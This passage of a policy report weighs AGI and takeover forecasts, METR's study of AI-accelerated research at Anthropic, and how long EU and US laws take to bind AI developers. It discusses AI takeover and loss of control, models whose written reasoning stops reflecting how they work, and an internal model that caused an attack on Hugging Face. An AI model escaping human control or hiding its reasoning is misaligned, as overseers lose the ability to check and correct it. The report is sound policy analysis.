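| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Kwa's model | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
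| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

These dates span 22 years. The two Metaculus questions give the best idea of how much the definition alone can change a forecast date. Their dates are four years apart, even though about 1,800 people answered one and 1,900 the other on the same site, probably with a large overlap. The institute's two groups used the same definition, so the three-year difference between their dates must come from different views about AI. Both gaps are much smaller than the 22-year span.

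The word "every" in the institute's definition probably explains much of the rest. AI abilities are uneven, so AI could surpass top professionals in most occupations long before it surpasses them in the last one. A legislator worried about hacking or about AI that builds better AI has little reason to wait for that last occupation. The median expert could be right about 2050 even if AI became dangerous twenty years earlier. But the panel's forecast may also be too late. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

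Different definitions can't explain all the disagreement. In Kwa's model, AI does 99% of AI research in about 2032. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures and found it plausible that the company's research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. The two events are almost the same, but the dates are about four years apart. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. Todd's estimate relies on these six months of steep growth, which are weak evidence of how fast the share will approach 100%, because the last tasks may be the hardest to hand over.

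A median also doesn't show the chance of an early date, which is what a government most needs to know. A government that starts in December 2026 and needs 30 months to bind developers would finish in mid-2029. If Alexander's "by 2027" means by the end of that year and his odds rise evenly until 2034, there is about a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived by mid-2029, five years before his median. Nobody can do the same calculation for the institute's panel from its median alone, so legislators who hear "2050" should ask what chance the panel gives to arrival by 2030.

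### Christiano's odds

Paul Christiano's estimates have probably influenced governments more than any panel's, because Hinton relied on them around the time of the Dublin meeting. Christiano sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years and some risk within 6 to 12 months. In his Toronto lectures, he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would have as little chance as one who tried to stop the US military.

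In the text of the lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano explains why he gives no percentage for the three years. He says there is no quantitative model of a takeover and no class of similar events from which to take a rate, so any number is a subjective opinion. For the extreme case in which companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, he does put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip". He doesn't expect them to do that, so he hopes the probability is much lower, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

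Hinton's figure of eighteen months probably comes from Christiano's lecture the evening before. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "material risk even within the next six to 18 months". Christiano was giving a range in which he thought a takeover possible. Hinton cited the far end of that range, and listeners could easily take it for the expected date.

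In September, Christiano estimated a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) and a 4% chance within one year (Inc. Russia). His one-year estimate was higher by November, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* also quotes him as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow.

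These numbers are roughly consistent. If there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and half of such cases end in a takeover, the risk is about 17%, which fits "significantly more" than 10%. But his estimate had risen a lot since September. If the risk he gave then rose evenly between the first and third years, it reached about 12% after 30 months. In November, he put nearly that much risk in the first year alone. A government that needed 30 months to act and had accepted his September odds would have had to reconsider its plans two months later, before it could have drafted a bill.

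One of his two reasons for the change was how well AI systems now do research in mathematics and computer science. He told his Toronto audience that the mathematical advances of October surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning, the field that produces AI, advanced as quickly. He conceded that machine learning is messier and that its experiments need scarce computing power, but companies are also investing far more in automating it. Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because a proof can be checked without an experiment, whereas an idea for training a better model has to be tried out, often at great expense. October's results therefore make a similar surge in AI research plausible, but they don't show that one is near.

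The other reason was a report on Anthropic that METR published on 5 November, four days before the first lecture. Much of the alarm that reached Dublin therefore came from a single study of one company.

La Nouvelle Tribune reports that in December 2024 Hinton estimated a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within thirty years. Spread evenly over that period, the risk is at most 0.7% a year. Christiano's near-term numbers are far higher, though the comparison is loose because Hinton was forecasting extinction, not loss of control.

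OpenAI's target is to have a model that does AI research by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress". Companies often miss targets, and an ambitious one helps to attract investors and staff. But OpenAI also decides how much computing power and how many researchers to devote to the goal, so its target is better evidence than an outsider's guess of the same date.

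### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic to test the mechanism behind the earliest forecasts, recursive self-improvement. If recursive self-improvement has begun even in part, any date that a forecaster derived from the old pace of AI progress is too late. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the pace on well-specified tasks was double that of the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

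Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces the main findings. The clearest public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models, including several unreleased ones, have climbed this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change. They attribute about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, though they call this figure very uncertain, and they think other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

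Several facts count against saying that progress has doubled:

- Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.
- Infobae's *No ha puesto freno a la IA* reports METR's own concern that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check.
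- In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".
- Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic's August statement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the private version of the same report, which METR read. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also told reporters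 that the public report understated the acceleration. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but readers of the public version would have thought the company was well short of doubling.

The figure of 1.4 is a more serious objection. It suggests that some of the change may be specific to Anthropic, for example because it caught up with competitors, and that frontier AI as a whole has sped up less. Governments care about the whole frontier because the most dangerous model could come from any company.

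Measures of individual productivity don't settle the matter. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company as much. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. Kwa (2026) argues that standard economic models still imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output if the new code is as good as the old, but others at METR disagree.

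People outside Anthropic have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose these cuts and did so. The arrangement makes it hard to find an honest error by METR, and it leaves legislators with a conclusion about the pace of AI that only a few dozen people can check.

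There is good evidence that AI development at Anthropic has sped up, and fairly good evidence that AI itself is a major cause. It is still uncertain whether the pace has doubled at Anthropic, and more doubtful that it has across the industry. Even so, opinion has shifted since the spring, when Todd said in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

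The remaining uncertainty makes a large difference to a date. Suppose a capability was 48 months away at the old pace. At twice that pace, it is 24 months away. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3 times the old pace, it is 37 or 16 months away. A government with a 30-month lead time would be in time at 1.3 times the old pace but late at twice the old pace. These figures assume that the pace stays constant. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, which could mean more acceleration. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

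Forecasters should apply the speed-up only to dates calculated from the old pace. The four-month doubling time already reflects some of the faster progress of 2026, so halving the 13.5-month forecast for reaching a working month because "progress has doubled" counts part of the acceleration twice.

### From a capability to a closing event

If a model did reach a time horizon of 167 hours in May 2027, Congress could still pass a testing law in June, and developers could still obey it. Getting from the horizon to a deadline requires further steps, such as showing that a model with this horizon could run AI research, that this would lead quickly to superintelligence, and that people could not control the result. Each step has its own probability and delay. Readers of a trend line tend to leave these steps out, although the trend is evidence only for the horizon itself. Second Thoughts objected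 in 2025 that many people had read METR's study as a forecast of AGI within five years, when it provides little evidence about AGI.

A government's deadline for acting could fall after AGI arrives or before it. Alexander separately forecasts the delay between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. Employers have to introduce the technology first, and regulations may stand in the way. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten, so a government that wants to prepare workers for lost jobs might still have years after AGI arrives. A ban on superintelligence, however, might have to come before AGI. An AI that is excellent at AI research but mediocre at law or accounting would not count as AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. If such an AI built a superintelligence, it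 would be too late for a ban even though AGI, as the forecasters define it, had not yet arrived.

AI takeover, as Christiano defines it, comes closest to an event that ends governments' chance to act, because nobody can then stop the AI systems. But the last useful date for a law may be earlier than the takeover. If a company trains a system in March and loses control of it in September, a rule on training that takes effect in June is too late to prevent the takeover.

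His odds also depend partly on what governments do. The coin flip is for development at full speed, while his "high risk" allows for some policy response. A government deciding how long it can wait needs the odds of a takeover if its own rule is not yet in force. Odds that already assume it will act make waiting seem safer than it is.

A company can cross a capability threshold while governments still have the power to act. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal by then and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models of mid-July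 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Governments could still act after July, but they lost time because METR's finding became public only in November. A law that takes effect when a company crosses such a threshold would have started almost four months late, unless it also gave the government access to the company's internal results.

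## Why acting later might work less well

A capability that arrives in 2028 creates a deadline for governments only if a rule that takes effect in 2029 would work much less well than one that takes effect in 2027. People who announce deadlines usually put more effort into forecasting the capability than into supporting this premise. Later rules could work less well for five reasons. AI could improve faster than people can supervise it, dangerous capabilities could spread to many more people, regulators could lose their means of finding developers, economies could come to depend on unregulated AI, and testers could become unable to tell what models can do.

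### Capabilities that outrun supervision

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He said this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind, as Salvaggio recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

Governments would have trouble keeping up well before any intelligence explosion, because testing takes time. If an agency needs six months to examine a model and order changes, and the developer builds a new generation every year, the agency will finish while that model is still the newest. But if AI's help with research cuts the developer's cycle to three months, the developer will have built two more generations by the time the agency finishes. More testers would shorten the review only up to a point, since some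 tests involve watching a model work for days.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%, and multiplying the elasticities around a feedback loop gives the loop's strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making AI 1% better makes research 0.5% more productive, and making research 1% more productive makes AI 0.8% better. The loop's strength is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. An initial gain of 1% leads to further gains of 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on, for a total of about 1.7%. If the strength were above 1, each round would add more than the one before, and the acceleration would sustain itself. By their rough calculation, today's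 loops are too weak for that, though they seem to be getting stronger.

Experiments with open-ended research also suggest that people are still essential to AI research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, worked with researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers and who wrote out the questions those papers addressed. AI agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, left more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent, and responded to criticism by adding caveats. There were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

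In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) finds a similar gap in company data. He compares the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark trends imply. The trend-based figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. This is a serious objection to using the trends as they stand, but it may give governments less extra time than it seems to. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the recent pace of one doubling every four months, AI would reach the benchmark figure on real work about 20 months later. The delay would be longer if the gap keeps growing, as Naam says it has.

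As long as people direct the research, this mechanism makes late action gradually less effective. A government that acts late has to supervise stronger models with less time for each, but developers can still stop a training run or withdraw a model. Late action would suddenly become much less effective if AI systems ran the whole research process and people could no longer correct them.

### Capabilities that spread

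A model's weights are the numbers its developer sets during training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. A company can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. If a government restricts a model after its release, law-abiding users may delete their copies, but the people the government is worried about will keep theirs.

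Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Open-weight models*, Epoch's overview of its research, gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, where the best open model is GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The four-month figure may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. If that applies to Epoch's index, the true lag is closer to eight months.

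Even without open releases, capabilities would spread as training becomes cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain who benefits and when. In their model, the performance p that a developer gets for an investment of i dollars depends on two conversions:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations and improves as chips get better, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better training methods. AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and better methods halved the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of a fixed capability by a factor of about 3.6 a year, which closely matches the fall in the price of training one image classifier, from over $1,000 in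 2017 to $5 in 2021.

The same improvement has two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys more performance, so the developers who already spend the most reach new capabilities before anyone else. If a capability costs $1 billion to train today and the price keeps falling at that rate, other developers will catch up as follows:

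| Training budget | Time until the budget buys that capability |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | Now |
| $50 million | 2.3 years |
| $1 million | 5.4 years |

By then, the developer with $1 billion will have a much better model, and its lead will be even larger if it has raised its spending. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at a few big companies, where governments can find them. Overseeing those companies can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and the companies can use their stronger models to build defences before weaker models spread.

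This favourable order does not hold in two cases. If better models eventually add little to a capability, the followers catch up completely. In some fields, such as biotechnology, defenders with a strong model may still be unable to defend against an attack designed with a weaker one.

An open release removes the training cost, so a company with $50 million would have the capability after four to eight months instead of 2.3 years. Users also don't need a data centre to run the model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier models within a year. Epoch also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

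Defenders use the same models as attackers. After it was attacked in July, Hugging Face had to rely on Chinese models to defend itself because the US government had made American companies limit theirs, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. A ban on open weights could therefore have hurt Hugging Face as well as its attackers.

Once a capability has spread widely, a government can no longer keep it in few hands. The government can still restrict the next model, so it loses control gradually across many capabilities. A government that needs 30 months to act cannot wait until a closed model shows a dangerous capability, because an open model with the same capability will probably follow within eight months. It would need a rule already in place, and that rule would have to cover developers in other countries.

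### Control points that wear away

Computing power is a convenient test for regulators because training frontier models takes large numbers of expensive chips in a few enormous buildings. In October 2023, a US executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than anyone had used until then, according to Lawfare. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Export controls on chips also work by targeting computing power.

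A legal threshold based on training compute weakens as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every nine months, it falls by a factor of ten in 30 months. Suppose lawmakers set the threshold at 10^26 operations because they expect danger to start there, and the law takes effect 30 months later. By then, a developer could build an equally capable model with 10^25 operations, and the law would not cover it. The nine-month figure comes from image recognition, so the rate for today's models could differ, but few dispute that the computing needed is falling.

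A fixed threshold would still cover the most advanced systems, because the leading developers spend more each year. It would miss the developers who follow them, as well as specialised systems. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, needed only a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, although similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

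An essay in Persuasion urgently calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence because governments may lose the ability to monitor its development. They can monitor it now because it is a huge industrial process, but the essay warns that the resources needed might become too small to monitor within a few years. Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of the same premise in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They argue that nuclear non-proliferation has been partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, while AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They conclude that governments should rely less on restricting access to AI, since one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat the restrictions.

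The disagreement is over what a ban or a licence would achieve while it lasted. A control point that lasts a few years is worth using if that is enough time to make superintelligence safe. But if open models will match the frontier within months, the effort may be better spent on defences. The argument for control is stronger for superintelligence, which nobody has built, and the argument for defences is stronger for hacking skills that are already spreading.

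The erosion is gradual, and regulators can reverse part of it. They can lower a threshold every year or combine it with capability tests, though each reduction brings more small developers under the law. Nobody has shown at what point monitoring would stop working, so the Persuasion essay's "few years" is a possibility rather than an estimate.

### Economic dependence and lobbying

The longer a technology goes unregulated, the more businesses depend on it and the more their owners stand to lose from a rule. Social scientists know this problem as half of the Collingridge dilemma. The sums at stake in AI are already large. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in mid-November 2026 at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Once pension funds and small investors own such shares, a rule that delays a model also costs voters money.

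Competition for investment also discourages companies from slowing down. Anthropic has suggested that companies worldwide slow down together, but according to a report by the news agency AFP in The Standard, nothing has come of this so far because the companies are racing to attract investment. Mohamed Kande, the global chairman of the accounting firm PwC, said in October that he saw no slowdown in the use of AI or in investment in it, since "Nobody wants to be left behind" (News India Times, 2026).

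Companies are lobbying both for and against new rules on AI. Platformer describes the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and more than 40 other companies and organisations formed after the July attack, as mostly an effort to protect open models from new limits. Amodei promised in June that Anthropic would put substantial money behind its own proposals for mandatory testing and for helping people who lose their jobs. A large company may want rules because it fears the technology, because rules burden smaller rivals, or both.

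The history of cars suggests that governments can still regulate a technology effectively after mass adoption. Amodei himself wants AI to be regulated like cars, aircraft and drugs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). When Congress passed the first general federal law on vehicle safety in 1966, Americans already had more than 90 million motor vehicles, and carmaking was one of the country's most powerful industries. The law still made carmakers fit seat belts and meet other standards in new cars. Deaths per mile driven fell by about three quarters over the next fifty years, though better roads, better medicine and campaigns against drunk driving also helped.

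Leaded petrol fits the entrenchment claim better. American companies began selling it in 1923, and workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year. Health experts warned about the exhaust, but the federal government did not order companies to reduce the lead until 1973. By then refiners, carmakers and drivers had all adapted to leaded petrol. The reductions were still very effective once they took hold. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and around 1990, partly because manufacturers also stopped using lead in food cans. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it in 2021.

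Both cases contradict the claim that a government can't regulate an industry after people depend on it, but they support the weaker claim that delay does harm. More than a million people had died on American roads before the 1966 law, and no later rule could undo the damage that lead had done to children. Two successes also can't show how often late regulation fails, and both had advantages that may not exist for AI. Refiners had other ways to make petrol that worked in engines, lead damaged the catalytic converters in new cars, and cars did not help to design better cars, as AI systems might help to design better AI.

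Governments can therefore still reverse entrenchment, but doing so gets harder the longer they wait. This is a reason to act early, though it doesn't imply a deadline in any particular year.

### Tests that no longer measure the danger

A rule based on testing works only if the tests can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. But models can become too capable for existing tests to measure, as the best ones have with METR's time-horizon tasks.

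Companies then turn to weaker evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and said that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys. The risk may still have been low, but a regulator could not have established that from Anthropic's argument.

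Better tests exist, but they take a lot of labor. For its study of AI-written research papers, the Princeton group spent more than a hundred hours reviewing records of the agents' work. An agency that had to do this for every new model would need many skilled people, whom the AI companies also want to hire.

Testers also read the intermediate steps that many current models write in ordinary language as they work through a problem. If developers adopt methods that do more of this work in a form people can't read, or if the written steps stop reflecting how a model reaches its answer, testers will lose one of their best sources of warning.

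The decline in tests' ability to reveal dangerous capabilities is also gradual, and money, access and research can reverse much of it. Its main danger is that it hides other events that end the chance to act. A government that plans to act when tests show a dangerous capability could wait for a result that the tests can no longer produce.

### The case that institutions can keep up

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-developed reason to doubt that any of this amounts to a deadline. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies, and that it will change society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

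They argue that AI moves from the laboratory to the rest of the world in stages, and that each stage takes time. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and organisations decide to use them, and the use spreads through the economy. A hospital that buys an AI system has to test it, train its staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A better model does little to shorten these steps. Harm from a product therefore appears while relatively few people depend on it, and regulators, courts and customers can respond before use spreads. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says the big effects will take "decades, not months or years".

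Programming offers some support for this view. Narayanan noted in September 2026 that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. People had expected this to make engineers obsolete and cause an explosion of new software, but the teams release software only somewhat faster and still need engineers. He expects the same in other office work, with people handing over every task they can specify and keeping the work in between, which gives them many chances to notice and correct errors. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list among their most important essays one arguing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, delay may make AI policy less effective, but gradually rather than suddenly.

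Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their May essay that an attacker does not have to wait for a hospital to change its procedures. Their argument about misuse depends on defenders keeping up. For years, freely available programs have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and these programs helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to build resilience through AI-assisted security checks for schools, hospitals and power grids, and through better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work no matter who built the model, so releasing an open model would not defeat them.

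The attack on Hugging Face is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI causes harm only after it is deployed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was a research model that the company used only internally and was testing with reduced safeguards. No malicious person had directed it. Limits on the speed of adoption gave no protection because the model had no customers, and a regulator who inspected only released products would not have inspected it.

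The incident does less to weaken their argument for resilience. Hugging Face survived, investigators worked out what had happened, and companies began to organise a common defence, which is roughly how institutions should respond as AI advances. But one recovery is little evidence of what would happen with a much stronger model. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the more general objection that even if AI's effects arrive gradually "at first", that doesn't show they will continue to do so.

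Their own description of the US government also weakens the case for waiting. They admit that the federal government is not good at the kind of work resilience requires, which involves action by more agencies, companies and local bodies than restricting a few developers does. By May 2026 the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. If institutions are this slow, a government that prefers resilience also needs to start early.

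The authors rejected scenarios of a sudden takeoff in 2025, but they have since made an exception to their framework. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In September he added that full recursive self-improvement could upset the balance that keeps people in control, and called it a more important and practical target for regulation than computing power thresholds. He still doubts that it would lead to superintelligence, because the remaining bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory.

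In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and they still expect organisations and people to set the pace of social change. Their position has moved closer to Amodei's, since the speed limits he proposed that month are meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, and they now differ from him mainly on how near it is.

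### How well each mechanism supports a date

A dated deadline needs a mechanism with a measurable pace and a point after which action largely fails. By that standard, the five rank as follows:

| Rank | Mechanism | Shape | Can governments reverse it? | Date it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diffusion | A cliff for each capability | No, once the weights are public | About four to eight months after a closed model has the capability |
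| 2 | Recursive self-improvement | A slope that may end in a cliff | Not after a loss of control | A wide range, from forecasts that disagree |
| 3 | Erosion of control points | A slope | Partly, with lower thresholds and other tests | A rate of decline, but no end date |
| 4 | Declining ability to evaluate | A slope | Mostly, with money and access | None |
| 5 | Entrenchment | A slope | Yes, at growing cost | None |

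The spread of capabilities from closed to open models comes first here because researchers have measured the lag and nobody can recall weights once they are released. The argument still depends on a forecast of when the first closed model will have a given capability. If that happens in May 2027, open models should follow between September 2027 and January 2028. A government that takes 30 months to bind developers would have had to start between March and July 2025 to have rules in force before then. If it started too late, it would lose control over that capability but could still act before the next one spread.

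Hinton's year depends on recursive self-improvement. If governments act too late to address it, the consequences could be permanent, but its date is far less certain. Entrenchment and weaker tests could make a late law slower to pass and harder to enforce, so governments might have to start earlier, but we can't work out the last possible starting year from either.

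## How long national laws take to bind AI developers

The examples so far have used lead times of 12 or 30 months. Actual lead times for AI rules range from almost zero, when an official uses existing powers, to more than six years for parts of the EU's AI Act. They depend mainly on how much has to be in place before developers can comply. An order to withdraw a model needs only someone with the legal authority to give it, but mandatory testing needs a regulator, agreed tests and people who can run them.

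### Six stages from a proposal to a penalty

A new rule usually goes through these stages:

1. **Proposal:** someone publishes a text that legislators can debate.
2. **Adoption:** the legislature passes the text and, in the United States, a president or governor signs it.
3. **Entry into force:** the text becomes law, often on a fixed date such as 1 January.
4. **Detailed rules:** an agency or a standards body settles what the law leaves open, for example which tests a model has to pass.
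5. **Application:** developers have to comply.
6. **Enforcement:** a regulator can investigate and fine those who don't.

The lead times below run from a rule's first published text to the date it applies. They are a little too short because they leave out the time spent drafting that text, and because a developer willing to break the law may ignore it until someone can impose a fine.

### The EU AI Act

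The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The law sorts uses of AI by risk and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which include frontier AI.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Parliament and the member states agree on the text | 32 |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, apply | 45 |
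| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys, apply | 87 |

The AI Act was slow to pass even by EU standards. According to the European Parliament's figures for 2014 to 2019, laws that the Parliament and the member states agreed at first reading took about 18 months on average from proposal to adoption. The AI Act also passed at first reading but took about twice as long. Laws that regulate a whole new field tend to be slower than average. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took 76 months from the Commission's proposal in January 2012 until companies had to comply in May 2018.

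For frontier AI, the 51 months are somewhat misleading, because the Commission's proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months into the negotiations, and Parliament added detailed duties for such models in June 2023. Developers had to comply 26 months after that and could face fines after 38. These figures are a better measure of how quickly the EU can respond to a new danger, but they still make it look faster than it is, because Parliament could add the duties to a bill that was already two years old. A new bill on recursive self-improvement would have to start from the beginning.

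The duties for high-risk uses show how long the detailed rules can take. They were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but the technical standards on how to comply were not ready, so the EU moved the dates back by 16 and 12 months respectively. It agreed on this delay, which many companies had asked for, in less than nine months.

The duties for general-purpose models did start on time. The Commission had asked independent experts to write a code of practice for them, which was quicker than waiting for formal standards. The experts finished it in July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. In the duties' first year, the Commission could not fine developers for breaking the rules, so compliance depended on the companies' willingness. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025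 comply.

### State laws in the United States

California's second attempt to regulate AI developers went from a bill to a binding rule in a year. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. In July, he added disclosure duties that followed the advice of an expert group Newsom had set up after the veto. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. As Tam explains in *United States*, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

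SB 53 took effect quickly partly because it requires little that is new. No agency has to design a test before a company can publish a safety framework, and the leading companies had already published theirs. California's calendar also helps, because the legislature must finish by mid-September, the governor has about a month to sign or veto bills, and most new laws take effect on 1 January.

In New York, two legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed it six months later, in December. Developers have to comply from January 2027. Illinois has gone further than either state by requiring an independent audit every year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) dates the passage of the Illinois bill, SB 315, to a few weeks before early June 2026. According to Tam, the audits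 begin in 2028, at least a year and a half later.

| Law | First text | Developers have to comply | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| SB 53, counted from the vetoed SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 |
| RAISE Act, New York | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 |

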